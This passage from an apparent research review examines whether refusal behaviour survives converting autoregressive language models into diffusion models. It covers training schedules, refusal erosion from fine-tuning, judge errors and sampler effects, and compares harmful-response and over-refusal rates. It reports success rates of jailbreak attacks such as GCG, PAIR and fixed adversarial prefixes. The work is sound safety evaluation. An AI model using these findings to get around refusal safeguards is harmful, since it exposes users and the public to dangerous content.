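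The shift could matter more for refusal than for mathematics. In an autoregressive model, the state at the last token of the prompt predicts the first word of the reply, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* showed that this state can hold a usable refusal signal. With the shift, the state still predicts the first word, so the signal stays connected to that word. Without the shift, the model has to carry the signal to the first blank through attention. It could learn to do that, but training data without refusals would do little to teach it. No one has tested this, though comparing refusal with and without the shift would be fairly simple.

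### Growing the block from a single token

An autoregressive model can be thought of as a block diffusion model with a block size of one. It finishes one token, moves to the next and never revises earlier ones. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* uses this to make conversion gradual, starting with blocks of one token and doubling the size at regular intervals until it reaches 32. Leaving out an optional warm-up period, the schedule is

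$$b(s) = \min\left(32,\ 2^{\lfloor s/\Delta \rfloor}\right)$$

where $b$ is the block size, $s$ is the training step, $\Delta$ is the number of steps between doublings, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If $\Delta$ were 1,000, the model would train on single tokens for the first 1,000 steps, on pairs for the next 1,000, and on blocks of 32 from step 5,000 onward.

Other developers enlarge the blocks faster or follow a different schedule. *DiCALM* (2026), which covers converting models that mix attention with convolution, describes blocks growing from 2 to 32 tokens between roughly 5% and 10% of the way through training. Wu and colleagues used blocks of 32 from the start. *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA2.0 trained with diffusion over the full text before returning to blocks. Its final design therefore looks closer to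 an autoregressive model than the design used in the full-text stage.

In *Efficient-DLM*, Fu and colleagues found that training with larger blocks generally moved the weights further from those of the source model. But the smallest blocks did not give the best accuracy, because they gave the model too little context for filling in blanks. Accuracy was highest with a block size of 16 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 64 for one with 4 billion.

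Block diffusion generates blocks from left to right, but the model can fill in the positions within a block in any order. The refusal "I can't help with that." has six tokens, so it fits inside the first block of 32. The model could therefore write the middle of a reply before the words that would make it a refusal.

The measurements so far suggest that models uncommonly fill in words out of order. Wang and colleagues found that refusal words appeared early in LLaDA and Dream. Fu and colleagues found a left-to-right tendency in their converted Qwen2.5 model, where later positions in a block took more denoising steps to fill, but they measured this on mathematics problems. These findings describe typical replies. They don't show how often a model answers a harmful request when it does fill in the words out of order, which is the case that matters most here.

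### Training on text without refusals

Most of the text used in a long conversion has nothing to do with refusing. A model trained on billions of tokens of such text could lose its refusal behavior because the text does not reinforce it.

Knowledge can fade this way. DiffuLLaMA correctly answered 18.5% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 45.4% for LLaMA 2. Gong and colleagues suggest that their training data may have been too limited to preserve the original model's general knowledge. DiffuLLaMA can't be used to test whether refusal fades too, because the model it was converted from had no safety training.

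Even a very long conversion doesn't erase everything from the original model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compares the internal states of Dream with those of LLaDA, which wasn't converted from an autoregressive model. After 580 billion tokens of conversion, Dream still showed the tightly coupled, local structure typical of autoregressive models. The paper compares only two models, and the structure it describes is much broader than refusal.

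Shorter conversions often use instruction data, in which nearly every example might be a helpful answer to a harmless request. Research on autoregressive models shows that such training can weaken refusal, but the size of the effect varies greatly. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless requests that the models initially tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. They tested whether learning to answer these requests would make a model answer harmful ones too.

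In the paper's most controlled experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained for 300 steps under each of nine conditions and then tested on 520 harmful requests. The share of replies without a refusal phrase ranged from 5% to 69%. The two extremes came from training sets that the model had initially refused at almost the same rate, 94% and 91%. In the 5% condition, the model could fit the training examples by learning a narrow rule about their wording. No such rule was available in the 69% condition, so the model apparently became less likely to refuse in general.

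Both a strong initial tendency to refuse and the lack of a shortcut were necessary. When the model initially refused only 33% of the training requests, it did not refuse 11% of harmful requests afterward, even though it had no shortcut. Each condition had a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable. Counting refusal phrases also doesn't measure whether the responses were harmless.

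This applies only partly to conversion. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose their examples to provoke refusals, and they describe the damage from ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest. Web text contains almost no cases of an assistant answering a request that the source model would have declined. An instruction dataset might contain some, such as answers to questions about killing a computer process, but probably not many. On this evidence alone, converting a model with ordinary instruction data should weaken refusal somewhat but not destroy it.

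Conversion may also do more damage than ordinary fine-tuning. It usually lasts longer, with 2,500 steps for the 7B version of Fast-dLLM v2 compared with 300 in the controlled experiment. It also begins with a task that the model does badly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless examples did more damage to safety when they called for large adjustments to the weights. These examples also pulled the model back toward its pretrained behavior, from before it had learned to refuse.

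At the start of a conversion, almost every example may call for a large adjustment. In the 30-billion-parameter conversions by Lu and colleagues, the denoising loss fell by about 12 during training, to around 4.6, so the source weights handled the new task poorly at first. If Bach and colleagues' result applies, the earliest steps would be the most dangerous for refusal, and introducing the change gradually could help even where it barely improves accuracy. But a large adjustment that teaches a model to handle blanks may not affect refusal in the same way as one that teaches it new content. Testing refusal at several points during a conversion would show whether it drops at the beginning.

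### How much training a conversion takes

The amount of training varies by a factor of several hundred. Gong and colleagues report less than 200 billion tokens for DiffuLLaMA and smaller related models, but DiffuLLaMA itself used 60 to 65 billion. The figures for SDAR, another block diffusion model, come from *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The figure for FLUID is an upper limit calculated from its number of training steps, batch size and maximum text length.

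| Model | Conversion tokens | Two-way attention | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 580 billion | Whole text | General text, code and mathematics |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | 60 to 65 billion | Whole text | General text and code |
| SDAR 8B | 50 billion, then 4 billion | Within blocks | Pretraining data, then instruction data |
| FLUID 7B | At most 2.6 billion | None | The source model's replies |
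| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 1.31 billion | Within blocks | Instruction data |

Wu and colleagues attribute their low figure to an attention pattern close to the source model's, which leaves less to relearn. Each training step can also change the weights that produce refusal, so a model that starts out refusing should mostly go on refusing after a light conversion. By this reasoning, Fast-dLLM v2 is more likely to keep its source's refusals than a model trained like Dream.

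Token counts, however, are only a rough guide to how much training changes a model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also matters, and Ye and colleagues warn that setting it too high erodes what the model learned before conversion. Ma and colleagues trained FLUID through a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), which limits how much the model can change however long training lasts.

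Even a small conversion can change a model's internal states a lot. Lu and colleagues retrained a model in place on a billion tokens and measured how far the states that represent the context had moved from the source model's. The average relative distances were 0.33 and 0.44 on their two measures, where 0 would mean no change. These distances don't show how much refusal was lost, because a large change might leave refusal intact and a small one might alter the part it depends on.

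More training can also repair some of what conversion breaks. The diffusion model RND1, which trained on 500 billion tokens, matched its source model on HumanEval, while the model that Lu and colleagues retrained in place on a billion tokens lost nearly all of its programming ability. Refusal might not recover the same way. Code in the training data can rebuild programming ability, but if the data contains no refusals, a longer conversion only gives the model more time to forget how to refuse. A developer who extends a conversion until benchmark scores return to normal could therefore make refusal worse.

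### Holding the new model's internal states near the old ones

Instead of training less, developers can penalize the model for drifting. *Don't Retrain, Align* describes a method called representation alignment, which uses a frozen copy of the source model as a reference. The frozen copy reads the complete text with causal attention, while the model being converted reads the same text with blanks and two-way attention. Training then rewards the second model for having internal states that point in the same direction as those of the first. The combined loss is

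$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \left(1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\right)$$

$L_{\text{diff}}$ is the loss for filling in blanks, and $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the two models' internal states at the same layer and position. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average covers every layer and token. $\lambda$, normally 10, sets the penalty's weight.

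The method made converted Qwen3 models better at programming. The share of HumanEval problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The training data was mostly code-related instructions, and the tests were programming tasks, so these results are not evidence about safety.

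The method could plausibly help preserve refusal, because any refusal direction lies in the internal states that it holds in place. The penalty also pulls the model's representation of the prompt back toward what the source model computed with causal attention. Two-way attention could weaken refusal by changing that representation.

But the penalty averages over everything in the state, and refusal may be only a small part of it. Two states with a cosine of 0.99 are almost identical by this measure, yet one has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 14% of its own length. If the refusal signal is smaller than that, it could disappear while the penalty stays close to zero. The penalty also applies only to text in the training data. A model converted on programming exercises might keep its old states for those and still drift on requests for help with fraud or weapons.

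Lu and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. They used a representation-alignment loss when they retrained their 30-billion-parameter model in place, but after a billion tokens of training, its context states had still moved away from the source model's by 0.33 and 0.44, and it had lost its ability to write long answers.

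## Comparing refusal before and after on plain harmful requests

The simplest way to test whether refusal survives conversion is to send the same harmful requests to the source checkpoint and the converted model, have the same judge score both sets of replies, and compare the harmful-response rates. The requests should be plainly worded, without jailbreaks, because a jailbreak might work only on diffusion models, making it hard to distinguish lost refusal from a new weakness. The test also needs harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

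The two runs should otherwise be as alike as possible, with the same maximum reply length and the same system prompt (the standing instruction a model reads before the user's message). They can't match completely, because the diffusion model needs a setting for the number of denoising steps and the autoregressive model it was converted from doesn't. The fairest setting is probably the one the developers recommend.

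### Qwen2.5 and three diffusion models

Few researchers have published even this basic comparison. The most direct one comes from Dumitrescu and colleagues, who needed baseline rates for their study of safety neurons. They gave harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three diffusion models. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the replies. These are the rates before the researchers altered any of the models:

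| Model | Relation to Qwen2.5 | Harmful-response rate | Harmful replies out of 313 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Source of Fast-dLLM v2 | 8.0% | 25 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | Converted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 22 |
| Dream-Instruct 7B | Converted from Qwen2.5 7B, almost certainly the base version | 1.9% | 6 |
| LLaDA-Instruct 8B | None | 2.6% | 8 |

The last column is reconstructed from the percentages. All 14 rates in the paper's table, including those for altered models, match a whole number of replies out of 313. A random rate would match only about 31% of the time, so 14 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

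Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2 form a true before-and-after pair. Fast-dLLM v2, the converted model, gave three fewer harmful replies than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so this comparison shows no sign that conversion weakened refusal.

### How much 313 requests can show

Three replies is a small difference, and chance alone could produce it. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two rates is

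$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of requests per model. For rates of 8.0% and 7.0% and 313 requests, the margin is 4.1 points. Conversion could therefore have lowered the true rate by about 5 points or raised it by about 3. A rise of 3 points would mean that Fast-dLLM v2 gives harmful answers over a third more often than its source, and this test could easily miss it.

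The test rules out a collapse in refusal. A model that had stopped refusing would answer most of these requests, as the base versions of LLaDA and Dream did in Wang and colleagues' tests. Fast-dLLM v2 answers far fewer, though refusals in its conversion data might have helped it keep refusing.

Both models received the same requests, so researchers could also compare them request by request. If Fast-dLLM v2's 22 harmful answers were all to requests among the 25 that Qwen answered harmfully, only three verdicts would have changed, and the margin of error would shrink to about 1 point. If the two models gave harmful answers to entirely different requests, 47 verdicts would have changed, 22 of them for the worse, and few people would say that safety alignment had survived. The totals would be 25 and 22 in both cases, but publishing the verdict for each request would show which case is closer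 to the truth.

Dream's rate is 6.1 points below that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a margin of 3.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But conversion probably didn't cause it, since Dream seems to have learned to refuse from its later instruction data. LLaDA, which had no refusals to inherit, scored about as low. Dream and Fast-dLLM v2 differ by 5.1 points, about five times the gap between Fast-dLLM v2 and its source. In these results, how a model learned to refuse seems to matter more than whether it generates text by diffusion.

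Finding smaller changes takes many more requests. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed for each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Change in the harmful-response rate | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 4% | About 1,100 |
| From 8% to 10% | About 3,200 |
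| From 8% to 15% | About 320 |

A set of 313 requests is thus about large enough to detect a near-doubling of an 8% rate, but too small to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%, the sort of change that would worry a developer with a well-behaved source model.

Repeating a request adds less information than asking a new one, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other. *The Tokens Strike Back* used three random seeds and accounts for this similarity by resampling whole requests to calculate its error margins, keeping all the answers to each request together.

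### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Dumitrescu and colleagues reported each model's score on school mathematics alongside its harmful-response rate. The mathematics score can reveal that a model has stopped working, but not that it has become too cautious, because nothing in the questions sounds dangerous.

Tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. Researchers working on diffusion models commonly use XSTest. If Fast-dLLM v2 declined many more of these requests than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does, it would be less useful in a way that its 7.0% doesn't show. Dream's 1.9% might come from recognizing harm well or from declining anything that looks suspicious.

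*The Tokens Strike Back* reports that LLaDA declined 9.7% of XSTest's harmless requests (95% interval: 6.5% to 13.2%). Refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases, which can miss some, so the true rate could be higher. LLaDA also has no autoregressive source checkpoint, so the figure can't show how conversion affects over-refusal.

A before-and-after test should report the harmful-response rate and the over-refusal rate together. If, for example, conversion cut the harmful-response rate from 8% to 4% but raised over-refusal from 5% to 20%, the converted model would refuse more often overall but would not necessarily be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

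### Dream and LLaDA in other tests

Other papers give baselines for diffusion models without a source checkpoint for comparison. Before trying their own attack, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, sent plain harmful requests to LLaDA, Dream, LLaDA-1.5 (a later version of LLaDA) and MMaDA (a diffusion model that handles both text and images). The requests in this table come from two public test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The keyword columns count every reply without a stock refusal phrase, and the classifier columns count replies that another language model judged harmful.

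| Model | HarmBench, keyword | HarmBench, classifier | JailbreakBench, keyword | JailbreakBench, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 49.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 48.8% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Dream | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMaDA | 87.3% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 33.0% |

Dream looks very safe here, as it did on StrongREJECT. But the zeros are less precise than they look, because JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 3% would still score zero about one time in 20.

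MMaDA gave harmful answers to roughly a third of plain requests, so generating text by diffusion doesn't make a model safe in itself.

The same researchers also compared the four diffusion models with two autoregressive models under standard jailbreaks, and concluded that both kinds resisted about equally well. Dream did best among the diffusion models. The results give a rough comparison between the two kinds of model, but they can't show whether safety alignment survives conversion, because only Dream was converted from an autoregressive model, and that model probably wasn't safety-trained.

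Results under attack are also a poor substitute for results on plain requests. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 17.7% of HarmBench's plain requests, but to none of them when the testers wrapped them in a well-known role-play prompt. Which model looks safer can also depend on the attack. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream under several attacks in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, using StrongREJECT among other test sets. A fixed adversarial prefix drew harmful answers from LLaDA 45.6% of the time and from Dream 0.1% of the time. With persuasive rewording, the rates were 7.9% for LLaDA and 20.5% for Dream.

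Comparing a converted model in one paper with its source model in another would be risky too. For LLaDA on StrongREJECT, Dumitrescu and colleagues report a failure rate of 2.6% using a classifier, whereas Wen and colleagues report 13.1% using keywords. Wen and colleagues' second measure, which grades each answer instead of counting failures, averaged 13.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the keywords may not fully explain the gap. Results under attack differ even more. Wen and colleagues found that one attack designed for diffusion models succeeded about 90% of the time on Dream with JailbreakBench, while Lee and colleagues found 36%. Differences this large would hide any plausible effect of a light conversion like that of Fast-dLLM v2.

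### What Google has published about DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma should be the best test case available, because the model it was converted from was already safety-trained. Google released it in June 2026, and the weights of both models are public. Its download page lists nearly two million downloads in a month.

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion used less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4 itself and had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the developers replaced some of the tokens in each 256-token block with random ones and trained the model to recover the originals. Gemma 4 couldn't denoise text before this stage. In the second stage, the model generated its own answers and reinforcement learning rewarded the good ones. At the same time, the model learned to reach them in fewer denoising steps.

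Either stage could have changed how often the model refuses. For the second stage, the developers adapted the data from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning. They list helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following as examples of what they wanted to improve. Safety isn't among these examples, but it could still have been a goal. If the adapted data still included prompts for which refusing was rewarded, DiffusionGemma was trained to refuse as a diffusion model. Otherwise, the rewards for helpfulness may have made it more likely to comply.

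The developers then compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on 20 benchmarks, none of which measures refusal or harmful answers. The model card describes separate automated and human safety evaluations, which Google conducted with its internal safety teams. These covered child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google ran them without safety filters, which is the right choice for studying how the model itself behaves.

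The card describes the outcome only in words. It reports that DiffusionGemma, "like Gemma 4 models", improves greatly on Gemma 3 and keeps unjustified refusals low. The card also has a table comparing the capability scores of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 side by side, so Google could have presented safety the same way.

The passage is also weaker evidence about DiffusionGemma because Google evidently adapted it from text about the Gemma 4 family. It closely follows the one in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* and refers to results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size. Google may still have run the tests on DiffusionGemma.

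Gemma 3 may also be a weak baseline. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that automatically generated attacks drew harmful answers from Gemma 3 in 32.9% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the run, and from Gemma 4 in 7.5% to 14.8%. A converted model could give harmful answers twice as often as Gemma 4 did in its worst run and still look safer than Gemma 3. The study compared models of different sizes (12 billion parameters for Gemma 3 and 31 billion for Gemma 4) and tested attacks instead of plain requests, so its results don't show how often DiffusionGemma would give harmful answers.

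The missing comparison should take less than a day to run. With thinking mode off (so the model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering), DiffusionGemma's answers averaged 829 tokens on a group of seven mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, and Gemma 4's averaged 1,816. At the speeds DiffusionGemma's developers report, answering 1,100 requests at those lengths would take DiffusionGemma about 10 minutes on one H100 chip, and Gemma 4 a little under three hours. Replies to harmful requests would have different lengths, so these times are rough estimates.

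If DiffusionGemma answers harmful requests at half the length of Gemma 4, as those averages suggest it might, its answers may contain less usable detail, and a judge might rate more of them harmless. Its harmful-response rate could then fall even if it refused exactly as often as Gemma 4. Counting refusals separately would detect this.

Safety results are also hard to find for other recent diffusion models. DiffusionGemma's developers compared it with LLaDA 2.1 Flash, Nemotron Diffusion and Mercury 2, again only on capability and speed. The benchmark tables for LLaDA2.0 and Fast-dLLM v2 also omit safety. Until someone runs the test on DiffusionGemma, we have to rely mostly on the comparison between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2.

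### Judges that count the wrong thing

Keyword judges are popular because they are fast and free. On HarmBench, LLaDA appeared almost three times as dangerous under a keyword judge as under the classifier. In an extreme case, an automated rewording attack on Dream using StrongREJECT had a 38.0% success rate by keyword matching, but an average harm score of 0.8 out of 100. Most of the replies without a refusal phrase apparently contained nothing useful to an attacker.

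Keyword matching can also undercount harmful replies. On JailbreakBench, it marked 25% of MMaDA's replies as harmful, while the classifier marked 33%. So at least 8% of the replies contained a refusal phrase but were still marked as harmful by the classifier.

The distinction can change a paper's main result. The first version of *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* counted every reply that wasn't a refusal toward the attack success rate, while a later version counts only harmful answers.

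Classifiers are better, but they disagree. In one jailbreak test in *The Tokens Strike Back*, LLaDA's harmful-response rate was 58.7% by HarmBench's measure, while Llama Guard marked 75.7% of the replies as unsafe. The intervals for the two rates don't overlap. Using the same classifier for both models avoids mistaking a difference between classifiers for a difference between models, but it doesn't remove the classifier's errors.

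Those mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. If $r$ is the true harmful-response rate, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ = 2% of harmless replies, it would flag about 6 of 313 replies from a model that never gives a harmful answer. Dream had 6 flagged replies, so its true rate of harmful answers could be close to zero, though nobody has measured how often Llama Guard 3 makes this mistake on these models. If conversion changed a model's style enough to raise $f$ from 2% to 3%, the judge would flag about three more replies, which is the whole gap between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2.

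Llama Guard 3 flagged only 61 replies across all four models, so one person could check them for false positives in an afternoon. Finding harmful replies that the classifier missed would take longer, since a reader would have to sample from the other 1,191.

Broken text can make a comparison misleading even when the judges agree. DiffusionGemma's developers give an example from the model after its first training stage. With only 48 denoising steps, it began to solve a physics problem correctly, then repeated closing parentheses until it ran out of space and gave no final answer. On a harmful request, the same failure would produce an empty reply, which most judges would call safe. The second training stage fixed most of these failures, so a tester comparing the two stages might see the harmful-response rate rise and wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had damaged refusal.

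One possible check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. *The Tokens Strike Back* reports it for harmful replies, alongside the harmful-response rates. High perplexity is a good warning of incoherent text, but this check won't catch a model that keeps repeating itself, because repetitive text is highly predictable. A tester would also need to look for repetition and empty replies.

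### Prompt formats and reply length

Chat models take messages in a fixed format, called a chat template, that marks who is speaking. Safety training uses the same format. If a tester leaves out the template, the model may treat a harmful request as text to continue rather than a question it could decline. This mistake is more likely when testing a model before and after conversion, because the two versions may run on different software with different defaults.

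DiffusionGemma's template can cause errors in several ways. Every conversation must begin with a specific invisible token. A marker in the system prompt turns on thinking mode, but even when this mode is off, each reply opens with an empty thinking section. A keyword judge that checks only the first few characters would find this formatting and miss any refusal after it.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that on tasks with images, the model sometimes omits the marker that ends its thinking, even when its reasoning is correct. This helps explain why it scored 54.3 on one such benchmark with thinking on and 66.0 with thinking off. In a safety test, software that looks for the answer after the missing marker would find nothing and might record a safe reply. Other software might pass the reasoning to the judge along with the answer, and the judge could flag a response that discussed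 harm but ended in a refusal.

A system prompt can change the results even when the format is right. Lee and colleagues tested a common defense that adds a reminder to behave safely. Averaged over three attacks on JailbreakBench's requests, the reminder lowered Dream's harmful-response rate from 18.5% to 15.8% but raised LLaDA's from 41.4% to 50.7%. Most of the increase came from the fixed-prefix attack, where LLaDA's rate nearly doubled. These results are for attacks, and the models might respond differently to plain requests. Still, a tester can't assume that the same system prompt will shift two models' results in the same direction. Running both models with no system prompt, and again with each developer's recommended one, would show how much of a difference in refusal depends on the system prompt.

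Reply length is a harder problem because a length limit works differently in the two kinds of model. An autoregressive model stops when it has finished, and the limit only cuts off replies that run too long. Many diffusion models start with a fixed number of blanks, so the limit is part of the model's input from the first denoising step. Wen and colleagues gave LLaDA-1.5 the same sensitive question with different numbers of blanks. It declined when there were few blanks, but when there were more, it acknowledged that the topic was sensitive and then gave potentially harmful content. They suggest that two-way attention lets the number of blanks influence the answer, although they illustrate this with a single question. Lee and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens, which is plenty for a refusal but short for a set of instructions, so their rates might have been different with a higher limit.

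## Separating what the weights learned from what the sampler does

A converted model differs from its source in its weights and in how it turns predictions into text. If it refuses less often, retraining may have weakened refusal in the weights, or the weights may still favor refusing while the sampler selects other words. A developer can replace the sampler in an afternoon, but restoring refusal in the weights requires more training. The two effects can also cancel out. On plain requests, Fast-dLLM v2's harmful-response rate was within about a point of its source's, which could mean that nothing changed or that the sampler offset weaker refusal in the weights.

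### How a sampler can change refusal on its own

Suppose a model has only two coherent replies to a harmful request: "Sorry, no", with 90% probability, and "Sure, yes", with 10%. A sampler that fills one position at a time picks "Sorry" first 90% of the time, and the model then always predicts "no" for the second position. Filling the second position first gives the same result.

If the sampler fills both positions in the same step, neither word can depend on the other. "Sorry" and "no" each still appear 90% of the time, but they appear together only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

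| Reply | One position at a time | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, no" | 90% | 81% |
| "Sure, yes" | 10% | 1% |
| "Sorry, yes" | 0% | 9% |
| "Sure, no" | 0% | 9% |

With the same weights, whether the parallel sampler looks safer than the sequential one depends on how replies are judged. A keyword search finds "Sorry" in 90% of replies from either sampler. If only "Sure, yes" counts as harmful, switching to the parallel sampler lowers the harmful rate from 10% to 1%, but if any reply containing "Sure" or "yes" counts, the rate rises from 10% to 19%. A third sampler that always picks the most likely word would produce "Sorry, no" every time.

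Committing only to the most confident words avoids most replies that mix refusal and compliance, but the model's intermediate predictions can still conflict. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) examined LLaDA's layers during its first denoising steps on jailbreak requests. In a late layer, "sorry" and "Here" both had high probabilities at different positions. By the output layer, the predictions had moved toward either refusing or complying.

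### Three runs that separate the causes

A tester can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the sampler by adding one run to the usual before-and-after comparison. The extra run uses the converted weights but generates text from left to right, one token at a time. The rates in this table are invented.

| Run | Weights | How the model writes | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
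| A | Source | Left to right | 8% |
| B | Converted | Left to right, one token at a time | 12% |
| C | Converted | In parallel, with the recommended sampler | 7% |

The total change is the sum of two differences:

$$C - A = (B - A) + (C - B)$$

Here, the new weights add 4 points and the parallel sampler removes 5, so the total change is only −1 point. A tester who skipped run B would conclude that the conversion had changed almost nothing. The separate effects are also easier to detect than the total. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the rise from 8% to 12% takes about 880 requests per run, whereas detecting the fall from 8% to 7% takes almost 11,000.

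Run B only approximates autoregressive generation. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) uses left-to-right decoding as one of several settings for LLaDA and cautions that the result is still a diffusion model. The network still attends in both directions, and the rest of the reply is still present as blanks. The difference between A and B therefore includes the change in attention as well as the change in weights. DiffusionGemma allows a cleaner test because it can also generate text autoregressively, with no blanks after the current word.

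Run C changes both the order in which the sampler commits tokens and how many it commits per step. A fourth run that commits one token at a time, in whatever order the sampler prefers, would show which of these changes matters. The "Sorry, no" example suggests that order alone should have no effect if the model's predictions are perfectly consistent with each other, but real models' predictions aren't, so order can matter too.

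### The same weights in five writing orders

No published test includes all three runs for a converted model and a safety-trained source. *A2D* (Yonsei University) comes closest, running the same Dream and LLaDA weights in five decoding orders. The table shows harmful-response rates under PAIR and ReNeLLM, two automated attacks that reword requests and were developed for autoregressive models.

| Writing order | LLaDA, PAIR | LLaDA, ReNeLLM | Dream, PAIR | Dream, ReNeLLM |
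|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3% | 51.9% | 19.4% | 49.4% |
| Right to left | 76.9% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Highest confidence first | 76.3% | 56.3% | 11.3% | 40.6% |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0% | 53.1% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| Random | 73.1% | 58.1% | 11.3% | 11.9% |

Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over different words, so the rule in the fourth row starts with the positions where the model has the fewest plausible options. Dream's developers use this rule.

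For LLaDA, order made little difference. The largest gap in either of its columns is 6.2 points, within the margin of error of about 10 points for a difference between two of its rates. That margin assumes 160 requests, since every rate in the table matches a whole number of replies out of 160.

Dream's results vary more, but the most striking ones are misleading. When Dream generates text from right to left, it looks almost perfectly safe because it mostly produces end-of-text markers instead of answers. The Yonsei researchers attribute this to its origin in Qwen2.5, which left it biased toward generating text from left to right. LLaDA, which was not converted from an autoregressive model, does not collapse this way. Random order may also have made Dream look safer partly by damaging its text.

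The fairest comparison for Dream is between left to right and lowest entropy first, because it should write well in both orders. The attack success rates were nearly identical, at 19.4% and 18.8% under PAIR and 49.4% and 50.0% under ReNeLLM, so Dream's preferred order had little effect on its safety under these two attacks. Putting the highest-confidence words first lowered the PAIR rate by 8.1 points, which is barely outside the margin of error.

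Li and colleagues found a larger effect on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak requests. LLaDA's harmful-response rate was about 10 points lower when the sampler chose at random which words to keep than when it kept the ones the model was most confident in. They think choosing by confidence favors compliant words and discards refusal words that are only slightly less likely. But more randomness also raised perplexity, meaning the text was less predictable and probably less coherent. Some of the drop in harmful responses could therefore come from harmful answers that no longer made sense. The Yonsei results for LLaDA show no consistent benefit from random order, so the effect may also depend on the attack.

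### The case that sampling matters in its own right

In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the sampler's importance to safety. They compare autoregressive and diffusion sampling and conclude that the choice between them plays a central role, distinct from that of the model's learned representations. If this holds for converted models, conversion could change refusal behavior even if it preserves the source model's representations of harm.

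They also introduce a signal that tracks refusal-related internal states at each step of generation. In some harmful replies, the internal state moves back toward refusal but not far enough to produce one, which they call incomplete internal recovery. This can't be seen from the text alone. A jailbreak detector built on the signal also worked on unseen attacks, and it added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defenses add.

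The Yonsei results don't contradict this claim, because even their left-to-right setting used a diffusion model that attends in both directions. Changing the decoding order within a diffusion model is a smaller change than switching from autoregressive to diffusion sampling. The claim's relevance to conversion depends on whether both samplers run on the same weights. If they do, a difference in refusal comes from sampling, but separately trained models also differ in what they learned.

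### Does denoising suppress unsafe text?

He et al. argue that diffusion makes a model safer. They tested LLaDA-1.5 with GCG, a standard attack that automatically optimizes text to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 16% of the requests in JailbreakBench, compared with about 50% reported for Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model.

LLaDA-1.5 was not converted from Llama 3 8B or any other autoregressive model, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. The two models had different pretraining and safety training, and the Llama figure comes from another paper. Any of these differences could account for the gap. He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 generate text strictly from left to right, to match the kind of model the attack was built for, so any-order generation can't explain the 16%.

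The attack may also have been a poor fit for diffusion models. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, tried two versions of it on LLaDA-1.5. A straightforward adaptation succeeded 12.5% of the time, close to He and colleagues' result. A version better suited to diffusion succeeded 49.5% of the time and took about a twentieth as long. This success rate is almost exactly the one reported for Llama 3 8B, so much of the diffusion models' apparent advantage may disappear once attackers adapt their methods to them.

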